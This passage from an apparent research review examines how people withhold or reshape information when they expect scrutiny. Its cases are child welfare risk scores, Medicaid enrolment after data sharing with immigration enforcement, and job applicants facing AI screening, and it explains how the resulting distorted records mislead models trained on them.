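*Saying ‘I'm not okay’ is extremely risky*, a study of queer parents after childbirth, summarises Fong's research, which found that poor mothers try to avoid situations where someone might scrutinise their parenting, and may play down mental health problems even when a health provider asks about them directly. In *Supporting the mental health and wellbeing of mothers*, mothers with child protection plans said they often withheld or falsified information when talking to professionals. *A systematic narrative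 review of the research evidence* found that homeless mothers may conceal their difficulties, play down their drug use or fail to report abuse because they fear losing their children.

A parent who asks for help may unintentionally trigger a child welfare investigation. For *Getting Eyes in the Home*, Fong observed investigations in Connecticut and interviewed mothers, investigators and the professionals who had reported the families. Teachers, medical staff and others often made a report because they hoped the agency could help a struggling family, rather than because they thought a child was in immediate danger. Across the United States, agencies find no substantiated maltreatment for 83% of the children they investigate, and 95% remain at home afterwards. Mothers still feared separation, and being reported damaged their relationships with the services that had reported them.

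State databases also keep a record of an investigation even when the agency finds no maltreatment, and staff can use it to assess risk if someone reports the family again. A mother who tells a nurse that she can't cope could therefore face consequences years later, even if the first investigation ends quickly.

Some families avoid the services altogether. *Social contexts and black families engagement in early childhood programs* (2025) reports that Black families in the United States value home visits from early childhood programmes, but argues that declining them can be a sensible response to a hostile climate. A visitor may notice a problem in the home and report it.

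### Scores built from service records

Caseworkers know that parents hold things back. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) quotes one who found records of drug treatment or housing help useful because families "are not always honest with us about what they need". Some agencies now use predictive models to score families from such records without asking the families anything.

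A well-studied example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to help decide which child welfare reports to investigate. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) explains that the process begins when someone, such as a teacher or relative, calls a child welfare hotline. The tool estimates risk from administrative records, and a call screener can follow or override it. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis* (2023) cites research finding that the tool's recommendations were racially biased and that screeners reduced the bias by overriding errors.

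Models like this use machine learning, a form of AI. According to *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022), most use a family's demographics (excluding race) and its history with child protection, and some add criminal, public health or benefits records. People who know which records a model uses could avoid the services that create them, as with the Army's suicide-risk model.

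Stapleton and colleagues held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly parents who had been through the child protection system and people who worked in it. Most were Black or Latina women in New York or California, so their views are not specifically about Allegheny. The researchers explained how predictive models work before asking for opinions, and only two participants had much technical knowledge.

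Many of the fears were about the agencies and could exist without a predictive model. One mother had called a domestic violence hotline for help, and child protection had investigated her and removed her child. The head of a private child welfare agency said that "people can't ask for help without a report". In the accompanying survey, 26 participants said they didn't trust child protection agencies to make unbiased decisions, and only one said they did.

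Participants also objected to the models themselves. One parent expected to have to "fight this computer system" as well as the agency. Another thought it unfair to judge her by how many of her neighbours had had child protection cases. Several said that past records reflect how agencies treat families more than how parents behave. Six previous cases, for example, might mean that the agency had failed to help six times. Of the 32 people who answered, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral.

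The two kinds of fear overlapped when participants discussed using models to offer families help. Some liked the idea, but others expected it to bring more families to the attention of child protection. A parent said this sort of pressure makes communities "hide in their struggles" instead of asking for support. The parent was speaking about communities in general, and the fear was of what an agency would do with a score. The workshops didn't measure whether anyone had withheld information or avoided a service because of a model. Parents can't respond to a model they don't know exists, as with the patients in Yarborough and colleagues' study.

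### Leaving Medicaid after agencies shared records

People may also avoid a service they trust if it shares records with an agency they fear. Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, had long assured enrollees that it would not use their information for immigration enforcement. KFF's *CMS Plans to Share Data with ICE Could Exacerbate Immigrant Families’ Fears* describes how the federal government reversed this policy in 2025.

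In June the health department told Medicaid officials to transfer personal information to the Department of Homeland Security, according to a timeline by the American research institute EPI. In July the officials signed an agreement with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Public Health Watch (2026) reports that the data from California included names, addresses and citizenship status. In August a federal court blocked the sharing for the 22 states that had sued. In December another order allowed some sharing of data on immigrants living in the country unlawfully, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services Transfers DHS Personal Information*.

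The health department told Axios that it wanted to stop undocumented immigrants from receiving benefits they were not entitled to (*HHS shares Medicaid enrollees' data for immigration enforcement*, 2025). In August, Medicaid's administrators also began sending states monthly lists of people whose immigration status they wanted checked. Michigan Public (2026) reported a director's statement that everyone on one list was still eligible. Enrollees therefore faced both checks for ineligible payments and a risk of immigration enforcement, and we can't tell from a fall in enrolment which of these drove them away. People were reacting to who might see their records, and no AI score was involved.

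#### What enrolment figures show

The most detailed figures come from Medi-Cal, California's version of Medicaid, which in 2025 also covered undocumented adults. A policy institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, published them in *Medi-Cal Enrollment Declines Amid Heightened Immigration Enforcement in California*. Enrolment in the group made up mainly of undocumented adults grew by 1.9% in the first half of 2025, then fell by 4.8%, or nearly 71,000 people, in the second half. Enrolment among other adults fell by 2.3% over those same six months.

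The researchers divided a decline of about 70,000 people between July and December into three parts. If the group had followed the same trend as other adults, it would have lost 33,400 people. ICE arrests could account for up to 13,700 more. The researchers considered the remaining 22,900, about a third of the decline, consistent with a chilling effect, in which eligible people stay away out of fear.

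This remainder may include people who left for reasons other than data sharing. Arrests in California more than tripled after May 2025, so people may have avoided public offices whether or not they knew about the data sharing. The governor had also proposed in May to freeze new enrolment of undocumented adults from 2026, and rising wages may have made some people ineligible. The estimate could also be too low, because not everyone whom ICE arrested had been enrolled, and some of the other adults may have left out of fear for an undocumented relative.

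KFF Health News' *Medi-Cal Immigrant Enrollment Is Dropping. Researchers Point to Trump’s Policies* reports that enrollment among immigrants without legal status fell by almost 100,000 over the same six months. The UCLA figure covers only adults, which may explain part of the difference. Total Medi-Cal enrollment fell by about 730,000 people, or 5%, between June 2025 and March 2026, according to CHCF's *What Data Tell Us About 730,000 Californians Who Have Left Medi-Cal* (2026). That decline resembled the one after eligibility checks resumed following the pandemic, so a drop in total enrollment is by itself poor evidence that fear is driving people away.

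Comparisons between states are inconclusive. *State sanctuary policies and the immigration enforcement activities across US counties* examined whether people used public programmes more after states adopted sanctuary policies, which limit cooperation with immigration enforcement. The estimates suggested higher participation, but none was statistically significant, and they were too imprecise to rule out a real effect.

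#### What people say about leaving

Surveys suggest that fear is much more common than enrolment figures indicate. KFF cites a 2025 survey in which 51% of immigrants were worried about health officials and providers sharing information with ICE, even before the government published its plans that November. People with this worry can stay enrolled because they need treatment.

*The role of nonfinancial factors* cites a survey in which 9.6% of adults in immigrant families with children said that they or a relative had avoided Medicaid or a related children's programme because they feared losing the chance of a green card, which gives permanent residence. This fear arose from a rule about immigrants who use public benefits, not from data sharing. Researchers didn't check the answers against enrolment records.

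Forecasts are even less direct evidence of how people behave. KFF's *New Public Charge Policies Will Likely Lead to Decreased Enrollment* (2026) estimates that between 1.4 and 4.1 million people could leave Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program because of immigration-related fears. The range is wide because nobody knows how strongly people will react.

Parker (2026) reported in *Louisiana's Reporting Law Chills Immigrant Medicaid Applications* that a state law was keeping immigrants and their children out of Medicaid even when they qualified. An undocumented parent may decide not to enroll a child who is an American citizen, because the form would put the family's address on record.

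Leaving the programme protects people less than never joining, since it stops the programme from getting a new address but doesn't remove one the government has already shared. Fear might therefore reduce new applications more than renewals, but total enrolment combines the two. Separate monthly counts of applications and renewals, for immigrants and for other adults, would show whether people were leaving the programme or never joining it.

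## How do job applicants change what they report when they expect AI screening?

In experiments, job applicants describe themselves as more analytical when they expect AI to judge them than when they expect a person to. They guess that analytical thinking will count in their favor with the AI. Applicants often have less to go on than the Indonesian families, who could guess that a television counted against them because a census taker asked about it.

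It is less clear whether applicants also lie more, because experiments on recorded interviews have had conflicting results. Some disabled job seekers say they would leave out parts of their history, but researchers have only recorded this intention in interviews, not observed it in real applications. Employers can reply that automated interviews still bring out more useful information than the usual methods, and field experiments provide some support for this.

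### More analytical for a machine

Goergen and colleagues call the shift towards analytical traits the AI assessment effect. They tested it in twelve studies with 13,342 participants, most of them recruited through the survey platform Prolific. In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. Some learned that an AI would assess how they approached a task, and others that a person would, but none learned what the task was. They then rated their agreement with statements such as "I would figure things out logically" on a seven-point scale. Average agreement with the analytical statements was 6.00 among those who expected the AI and 5.59 among those who expected a person. For the intuitive statements, the averages were 4.20 and 4.82. Both gaps were a little over 0.4 standard deviations.

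The researchers also advertised a real event-planning job on the freelancing site Upwork, in two versions that differed only in whether an AI or a human would assess applications. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical), averaging 4.41 when an AI would assess them and 4.02 when a human would. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because the researchers could not guarantee random assignment on the site, but the applicants were seeking paid work.

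The 1,789 participants in the ranking task described earlier also had something at stake, a place in a research pool. They ranked eight attributes, four of them analytical, and the researchers added up the positions of those four. The total is 10 if all four are at the top, 26 if they are all at the bottom, and 18 if they are evenly mixed with the others. The median was 18 among participants who expected a person to judge the ranking and 16 among those who expected an algorithm, a difference equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up two places.

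Comparing two groups does not show which one describes itself more accurately, so Goergen and colleagues asked some people to describe themselves with no mention of assessment, then again for an assessor at least four days later. Among those whose second description was for an AI, the average analytical rating rose from 5.39 to 5.87. Other participants described themselves for both kinds of assessor, averaging 6.00 for the AI and 5.52 for the human. The unassessed answers are the closest these studies come to a true value, although people may flatter themselves in any questionnaire.

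In a sample of 1,166 Americans chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity, the effect did not vary significantly with people's knowledge of AI, their attitude to it or their experience of applying for jobs, but it was stronger among younger people.

In an exploratory analysis, people who expected an AI to assess them also rated their creativity, risk-taking, attention to ethical and social matters, and effort lower. This fits less well with a deliberate attempt to impress. An applicant might think that software ignores creativity, but has little to gain by promising less effort. Some people may care less about a task that a machine will judge, which may also explain the short symptom reports in the Würzburg experiment.

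### The belief behind the effect

Participants in the college study thought the AI put much more weight on analytical attributes than a person would (5.79 versus 4.19 on a seven-point scale), and those who believed this more strongly described themselves as more analytical. This is only a correlation, so Goergen and colleagues also tried to change the belief. The extra emphasis on being analytical disappeared when people considered that their assumptions might be wrong.

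In a more pointed version, people first wrote down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. They then ranked the analytical attributes even lower (median 21) than people who expected a human judge (20) or people who expected an algorithm but didn't get the prompt (19). People may have guessed from the prompt what the researchers wanted, but the result again suggests that expectations drive the effect.

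Keeping a human in the process only partly removed the effect. When participants heard that an AI would handle the early stages and a person would make the final decision, their median score was 19, compared with 18 for AI alone and 20 for a human alone.

The earlier survey, which was separate from the twelve studies, suggests that applicants can change their behaviour even when no AI is assessing them. It covered job applicants who had taken a game-based test using hiring software that "doesn't use AI", according to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where one of the researchers works. Applicants still leaned towards thinking that an algorithm had judged them, and this suspicion was linked to reported changes in behaviour.

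That weak link may not be causal. Applicants who had tried hard to game the test might afterwards have found it easier to imagine an algorithm scoring it. The survey also asked about an "algorithm", which could mean a fixed scoring rule, so applicants who suspected one may have been right.

### Would employers choose different people?

Goergen and colleagues considered a hypothetical employer that accepts anyone whose analytical rating is above 6. They estimated that 27% of participants would be selected under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Other thresholds gave similar patterns.

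This is a simulation, and a threshold of 6 is close to the average rating, so a shift of half a point moves many people past it. Some people would also cross it because their answers vary from day to day. Many employers have a fixed number of places, and if every applicant added half a point, an employer choosing the top ten would choose the same ten. The choice changes only when some applicants exaggerate more than others, for example if one whose honest rating is 5.5 reports 6.1 and overtakes another who honestly reports 5.8.

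The researchers warn in an article for managers, *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior*, that companies may be "screening out exactly the candidates they need". The University of St.Gallen's announcement of the study adds that employers could lose diversity in thinking styles and personality. Both are plausible, but the twelve studies did not follow anyone into a job, so they can't show that employers hire worse people.

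The studies are good evidence that applicants who expect AI screening are selective about what they emphasize. They don't show that applicants lie, since almost any ranking could be a fair self-description, and they leave open whether applicants also invent things.

### Invented stories in recorded interviews

Psychologists use the term "impression management" for attempts to control how others see us. In an interview it can be honest, such as pointing out a relevant skill, or deceptive, such as making up an achievement. In *From Opacity to Transparency*, Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues studied both kinds in video interviews that people record alone, answering set questions.

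In a simulated interview for a managerial job, 466 people expected to be evaluated by a human, by an AI, or by an AI whose criteria the researchers had explained. Afterwards they rated statements such as "I told fictional stories to best present my credentials" from 1 to 7. Those who expected an AI but were not told its criteria scored 0.45 points higher on deception than those who expected a human, and 0.45 points lower on honest self-promotion. Those who were told the AI's criteria did not differ significantly from those who expected a human on either measure. Raising the performance bonus from $4 to $12 made no significant difference in the two AI groups.

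The researchers repeated the test with a real job at stake. They interviewed 398 people for 100 places on a two-hour writing task that paid $50. Applicants again reported more deception with an unexplained AI than with a human, this time by 0.42 points. The average across all groups was 1.51, near the bottom of the scale, so most people admitted to little or no invention.

People may be unwilling to admit to deception, so Lakhiwal and colleagues also had outside evaluators compare each interview with a writing sample from the same person. The evaluators saw more signs of embellishment in the unexplained AI group (3.55 out of 7) than in the human group (2.92). They also rated the unexplained AI group's performance about 0.4 standard deviations lower. Human ratings decided who got the work, so the applicants who expected an AI were responding to their belief that it would assess them.

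In the simulated interviews, the video platform's AI rated people's "affinity", a mix of traits such as politeness and compassion, from their facial expressions. The group that faced an unexplained AI averaged 61.4 out of 100, compared with 56.8 for the group that expected a human. A change in behaviour can therefore raise software ratings while lowering human ones, although these ratings come from separate experiments and measure different things.

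In an earlier experiment, reported in *Is anybody listening?*, Langer, König and Hemsing (2020) had 124 people, mostly German students, record spoken answers in a mock interview. Those who expected automatic evaluation reported using deceptive impression management less than those who expected a human rater. They also gave shorter answers and felt they had fewer opportunities to perform.

Shorter answers leave less room for invention, which may explain part of the result. The students also had no real job to win, but Lakhiwal and colleagues found more deception in interviews that were also simulated, so that can't be the whole explanation. *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces* (2024) found that different AI interfaces could raise or lower both honest and deceptive impression management. How an automated interview looks and what applicants know about it may matter as much as its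 use of AI. In the German card-drawing experiment, too, people told bigger lies to an algorithm than to a person only when they didn't know its rules.

People may also change how much of the work they do themselves. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people to write captions for 20 images, with a $1 bonus for each caption ranked in the top 30%. This was a work task, not a job application, but employers often ask applicants for similar samples. People who expected ChatGPT to grade them wrote longer captions than those who expected a graduate student (251 characters against 229) and spent less time on them (85 seconds against 94). Among captions of the same length, both human and AI graders rated those from the ChatGPT group slightly lower.

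Applicants who expected an AI judge were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, including AI, an increase of 9.7 percentage points. The researchers inferred this mainly from pasted text. Captions written with these tools tended to be better, so tool use doesn't explain the drop in quality. But an employer who wanted to see how applicants write would have received less of their own writing from this group.

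### Disability and gaps in a work history

Applicants with a disability face a harder choice, because revealing it may lose them the job. For *Surveilling Suitability*, Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues (2026) spoke to 19 disabled Americans, nine of whom had experience of AI hiring interviews. Some described masking their disability by controlling their gestures and tone of voice and rehearsing answers. An autistic participant expected software to take off points for poor eye contact.

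The researchers then showed participants a promotional video for an AI interview product and explained how such products can use faces and voices to score people. Several said they would become more guarded. They considered withholding jobs or education that might suggest a disability, though they recognised this would hurt their chances. This was a small group saying what they would do just after hearing about the technology's most intrusive features, which not all systems have. The widely used tool in a field experiment described below scores only the transcript.

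Disabled job seekers also withhold information from human recruiters. Public Health Post's *Disability Disclosure* summarises research in which they kept quiet about the accommodations they needed for fear of repercussions. Video calls worked better for disclosing an invisible disability, perhaps because facial expressions help to build trust. A recorded interview also uses video, but no interviewer is there to respond.

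This was the main difference for the people Kameswaran and colleagues interviewed. Some had deliberately mentioned their disability to human interviewers to see how they reacted, and treated discomfort as a warning about the workplace. Others used the conversation to counter stereotypes. A blind teacher, for example, liked to give a model lesson to show what she could do. An AI interview removes most of these benefits of disclosure, while applicants may still expect a penalty. As in the earlier example of the new mother, this should lead them to disclose less. The interviews can't show whether it does, because the researchers did not compare what applicants told recruiters with what they told machines.

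Not every omission is a choice. In research by the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), some people said that the application had no place to mention a visual impairment. Of 323 participants, 105 had gone through an automated step when applying for their current job. AFB also reports that a third of those who took an automated screening test found it not fully accessible. An applicant who can't complete a test without help may have to reveal a disability just to be assessed. (Applicants may also decline to state their race or sex, which matters for hiring audits.)

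AFB also warns that AI may exclude people with a gap in their résumé. This gives applicants a reason to disguise a gap, such as by listing jobs without exact dates, and someone with a criminal record has a similar reason to leave it out. But having a reason to hide something is not evidence that applicants do so, and a human recruiter may hold the same gap or conviction against them.

### Applicants who drop out

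Some applicants drop out when they face a new kind of interview. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 3,296 applicants for real American technology jobs to different next steps. When applicants only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did so. Only 68% continued when the next step was a live online interview, and 40% when it was a recorded interview. Women were about 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview, and many well-qualified applicants also dropped out.

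The invitation to the recorded interview also said whether AI or the hiring team would evaluate it. Completion was 3 percentage points lower when the invitation named AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The estimate makes a reduction of much more than 7 points unlikely. Having to record answers alone deterred far more people than the prospect of AI evaluation. In a separate survey experiment, people thought that recorded interviews were less fair and that employers invited more competitors to them.

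Dropout was also high in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), where about 75% of the people invited to a 30- to 40-minute AI interview did not complete it. No group was assigned an equally long interview with a human, so people may have dropped out because they disliked AI, because of the time required, or both. Five months later, 16% of those who had not completed the interview listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who completed it and failed. The researchers take this as a sign that people who finish are searching harder for work.

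### What employers learn from automated interviews

Employers have a financial reason to accept some distortion. In the experiment by Almog and colleagues, grading all the captions cost $11.67 with AI, excluding a day of programming, and $6,480 with graduate students. Employers can also argue that they learn more from a structured automated interview than they otherwise would.

The largest test of this is *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), which covered about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Applicants spoke to a human recruiter or an AI voice agent, or could choose between them. They knew that the AI only asked the questions and that human recruiters read or heard the interviews and made the decisions.

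Job offers went to 9.73% of applicants assigned to the AI interviewer and 8.70% of those assigned to a human. Applicants in the AI group were also 17% more likely to be hired and stay for at least a month. The AI covered more topics on average, and 42% of its interviews met the researchers' standard for completeness, compared with 39% of human-led interviews. Applicants' answers to the AI contained more of the features that predicted an offer in human-led interviews. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the productivity of those hired did not fall.

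This supports the employers' case, though it doesn't show that applicants were more honest. A transcript can contain more relevant answers without those answers being true. But if the AI had mostly drawn out false claims, more of the new hires might have left or performed badly. The experiment provides little evidence about the AI assessment effect, because a person judged every applicant. Five percent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical problems in 7% of cases. The recruitment firm supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post there after the study.

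Aka and colleagues came closer to checking what applicants had claimed. Their AI interviewer asked follow-up questions about the skills a job required and rated each one. In one experiment, about 21% of those who completed the interview got the lowest rating, "Not Familiar", for a required skill they had listed on their résumé. A human expert who scored 60 recorded interviews agreed with 96.1% of the AI's judgements about whether people had shown any proficiency. Some of these applicants may have been nervous or out of practice, but many had probably overstated their skills, which helps applicants less when an interview tests their claims.

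The AI interviewer also seemed to improve the shortlists. When recruiters saw its report as well as the résumé, 46% of the people they shortlisted passed a final interview with a manager who didn't know which method had selected them. Without the report, 29% passed. A second experiment found a similar gap of 20 percentage points, but the result was too uncertain to rule out chance. Two of the four researchers work for the company that makes the interviewer.

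In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, a commercial AI tool and professional recruiters rated the same recorded interviews, and the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found a new job or held a senior one. These outcomes don't measure how well applicants did their jobs, and some applicants may have been good at impressing both the AI and their later employers. Even if applicants tailored their answers, though, the scores still contained useful information about them.

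## How does strategic reporting distort training data and models?

An employer that relies on tailored answers may choose the wrong person. If it also trains its next model on those answers, the model can repeat the mistake for everyone who applies later. The harm depends on which part of the data is wrong. A model can partly correct for false features if its labels are accurate, but it learns false labels as if they were true, and it learns nothing about people who didn't apply. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't correct the labels or add data about the people who are missing.

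A model can also change the data it later learns from. After several rounds of retraining, its predictions may match people's recorded answers but still be wrong about the people themselves. Mathematical models show how this can happen, and experiments have reproduced parts of it. Most measurements from working systems are of distorted records, not of the models trained on them.

### False features, false labels and missing people

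Suppose a clinic wants to predict which of its 1,000 patients will have a mental health crisis within a year. Its model has one feature, the answer to a yes-or-no question about severe distress. The training labels come from hospital records, which patients can't easily falsify. Of the 200 patients in severe distress, 80 later have a crisis (40%). Of the other 800, 40 do (5%). If everyone answers honestly, the model learns to predict a 40% risk for patients who answer "yes" and a 5% risk for those who answer "no".

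Now suppose that half of the distressed patients answer "no", and that they are as likely to have a crisis as those who answer "yes". The 100 patients who still answer "yes" have a 40% risk, as before. But 80 of the 900 people who answer "no" will now have a crisis, a risk of about 9%. These predictions are correct on average for the answers patients actually give, but the model can no longer distinguish the 100 people hiding their distress from the 800 who are well.

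The result is worse if patients begin to hide their distress after the clinic has trained its model on honest answers. The model then estimates a 5% risk for everyone who answers "no", when the true figure is 9%.

False labels do a different kind of damage. If the clinic took its labels from patients' later answers, as the Japanese university did, it would record as healthy anyone who kept denying distress, and even a truthful classifier would reproduce the error. The US Army's suicide-risk model was trained on better labels, recorded suicide attempts, so it could give a high score to a soldier who had denied being suicidal.

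People who avoid the clinic contribute no features or labels to the training data. The model may still score them later, for example if they arrive in an emergency, but it will have learned from people who were willing to come in earlier.

### Two groups with the same risk

False labels can make two equally vulnerable groups look very different. In this invented example, people in group B are much more likely to hide their risk than people in group A, and nobody who is safe answers "yes".

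| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 |
| Truly at risk | 100 (20%) | 100 (20%) |
| At risk but answer "no" | 20 | 80 |
| Recorded as at risk | 80 (16%) | 20 (4%) |

If the labels come from these answers, the model learns to predict four times as much risk for group A as for group B. This can happen even if the data doesn't record anyone's group, as long as it includes features that differ between the groups, such as postcode or occupation. A clinic that divided 100 appointments in proportion to predicted risk would give 80 to group A and 20 to group B, although both groups need the same number. The predictions would look accurate in an audit that compared them with the recorded answers.

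Accurate labels would reverse the pattern. Suppose the clinic later found out who had been at risk. Among the people who answered "no", it would find 20 of 420 in group A (about 5%) and 80 of 480 in group B (about 17%). A model trained on these labels would treat a "no" from group B as 3.5 times as risky as a "no" from group A. This is right on average, but it would make the 400 people in group B who truthfully answered "no" look riskier because 80 others had concealed their risk.

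Real groups plausibly differ in how much they conceal. Active-duty American service members, for instance, were more likely than reservists to report depression to researchers but not to the military. That comparison can't establish a gap nearly as large as the four-to-one gap in the example.

### Why more data doesn't help

A larger sample reduces errors due to chance, but not errors due to strategic reporting. With 500 people in group B and a recorded rate of 4%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.3% to 5.7%. With 50,000 people who answer in the same way, it runs from about 3.8% to 4.2%. The true rate is 20% in both cases, so the larger sample only makes an analyst more confident in a wrong estimate.

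Missing answers cause the same problem when they are missing not at random, meaning that whether an answer is missing depends on what it would have been. Other gaps are easier to handle. Suppose first-year students often ignore a survey, but distressed first-years are just as likely to reply as other first-years. The university knows which year everyone is in, so it can give more weight to the first-years who did reply. It can't make the same correction if distress itself keeps students from replying, because it doesn't know which of the students who didn't reply are distressed.

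For example, suppose a university surveys 1,000 students and receives 650 replies, of which 50 report severe distress. Distressed students may have replied at the same 65% rate as everyone else, in which case about 77 students are distressed. Or 200 may be distressed, of whom 50 replied, along with 600 of the other 800. Both would produce the same 650 replies. Surveying 100,000 students at the same response rates would leave the same two explanations. The university needs information from outside the survey to choose between them.

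Retraining can make the problem worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, studied organisations that see outcomes only for the people they accept, such as a bank that learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. They give a deliberately simple example in which every applicant would repay. Nine-tenths of applicants are of one type, *x* = −1, and the rest are of another, *x* = 1. The bank's model has a single setting, θ, which can be anything from 0 to a maximum *B*, and it estimates the chance of repayment as:

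1 / (1 + *e*^(−θ*x*))

When θ is 0, the model gives both types a 50% chance of repaying. Raising θ raises the estimate for the rare type and lowers it for the common type. If the bank could see what everyone would do, its best setting would be 0, because any increase makes the predictions worse for 90% of applicants. But when θ is above 0, the bank lends only to the rare type, so its records cover only them, and they all repay. The maximum θ fits those records best, and it gives the common type the lowest possible estimate. One round of retraining therefore makes the bank's predictions as inaccurate as its model allows, no matter how many loans it has made.

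Applicants in this example don't hide anything, and strictly speaking their labels are missing at random, because the recorded type fully determines whose labels are missing. A clinic has a harder problem when patients choose to stay away, because it can't see why.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a remedy that uses the features of rejected applicants. The bank sets an upper and a lower limit on each rejected applicant's chance of repaying, then trains its model for the worst case within those limits. Each retraining comes closer to what the bank would have done with full information when fewer labels are missing and the limits are closer together. In a simulated lending market, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every label. But the bank still has to justify the limits, and the method can't cover people who never apply, because the bank doesn't have their features.

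### When a model changes the answers

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of predictions that affect what they predict. In its opening example, a bank expects a customer to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The theory also covers people who change what they report because of how a model will use it.

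In this theory, θ stands for a model's settings and *D*(θ) for the data that people produce when an organisation uses that model. The loss, ℓ(*Z*; θ), measures how wrong the model is about one person's record, *Z*. Organisations often deal with changing data by retraining on the latest records:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(*Z*; θ), with *Z* drawn from *D*(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model.

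Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 patients a clinic sees each year have suicidal thoughts. The clinic's very simple model predicts one number, the share of patients who will admit to them. When the prediction is higher, the clinic plans more follow-up calls and more patients hide their thoughts. If each percentage point in the prediction leads another 2.5% of the affected patients to hide, then:

next prediction = 20% × (1 − 2.5 × current prediction)

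| Round | Prediction | Affected patients who hide their thoughts | Patients who admit to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 25% | 15% |
| 3 | 15% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 31.3% | 13.8% |
| Stable point | 13.3% | 33.3% | 13.3% |

At the stable point, the prediction matches the answers exactly, so further retraining changes nothing, and the clinic's records show no sign of a problem. But the share of patients with suicidal thoughts has stayed at 20%, and about 67 of those 200 patients are hiding those thoughts.

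#### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining approaches a single stable model if the loss function is sufficiently well behaved and:

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount. The distance between two sets of data is the least work needed to turn one into the other, like moving earth between piles. The constant β limits how much a change in the data or the model can alter the slope of the loss, which guides training. The constant γ measures how sharply the loss curves around the best model. Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

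In the clinic example, with squared error as the loss, β and γ are equal and ε is 0.5. The distance from the stable point therefore halves with each retraining, from 6.7 percentage points to 3.3 and then 1.7. If patients were twice as responsive, ε would be 1 and the condition would fail. A prediction of 20% would make all the affected patients hide, so the next prediction would be 0%. The clinic would then plan no calls, everyone would answer honestly, and the prediction would return to 20%. Retraining would repeat this cycle indefinitely.

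*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that retraining is not guaranteed to settle if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. One assumption, that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data, may not hold for systems with cut-offs. If many people score close to a cut-off, moving it slightly could lead many of them to change their answers at once. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which a response this abrupt means that no stable model exists.

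#### Low error can encourage hiding

A stable model may not have the lowest possible error on the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues call the model with the lowest such error "performatively optimal". In the clinic example, this model predicts that 22.5% of patients will admit to suicidal thoughts. That is higher than the true rate, and it leads 56% of patients with suicidal thoughts to hide them, so only 8.75% of all patients answer "yes". Answers are easier to predict when nearly everyone gives the same one, so the average squared error is 0.099, compared with 0.116 at the stable point. A clinic that searched for the model with the lowest recorded error would end up encouraging more patients to conceal their thoughts.

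Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models are close together when the data respond only weakly to the model and the loss function meets certain conditions. Both are still defined by the recorded data, so if the labels come from patients' own answers, neither definition refers to how many patients are actually suicidal.

The researchers also simulated retraining on real credit records. Simulated applicants could change features such as their number of open credit lines but not their age, and the changes didn't affect whether they later defaulted. The labels therefore stayed accurate, as they might at a bank that eventually sees who repays. A clinic that relies on patients' own accounts of suicidal thoughts has no comparable outcome to check its labels against.

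### People who act as their score predicts

A score can also change what people do, so the labels accurately record behaviour that the score helped to cause. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, tested this with 566 people on Prolific. Each played a borrower in a game with small real payments. An investor could keep 10 units of money or hand them all over, in which case the borrower received 30 and could repay any amount, including nothing.

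Participants first answered questions about themselves without knowing why, so they had no reason to tailor their answers. For some of them, a machine-learning model then used these answers to predict whether they would repay more than 10 units. The model was right 63% of the time on test data. Participants decided how much they would repay under each prediction before learning which one applied to them.

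| What borrowers were told | Average repayment |
|---|---|
| No prediction | 12.15 |
| The algorithm predicted more than 10, and the investor knew | 13.45 |
| The algorithm predicted 10 or less, and the investor knew but invested anyway | 9.13 |
| The algorithm predicted 10 or less, and the investor didn't know | 10.45 |

Borrowers' repayments moved towards the prediction, mainly when it was wrong about them. Generous borrowers who saw a prediction that they would be selfish repaid 9.49 on average, compared with 13.73 for generous borrowers who saw no prediction. Selfish borrowers who saw a prediction that they would be generous repaid 12.46, compared with 9.41 for those who saw none. Correct predictions made no significant difference. As a result, the predictions were 19.4% more accurate when borrowers knew about them than they would have been in the group that saw none.

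A developer who looked only at repayments would overestimate how well the model judged people. This finding depends on how Bauer and Gill decided which borrowers were really generous. They used an established survey question, which correctly classified only 63.4% of the borrowers who saw no prediction.

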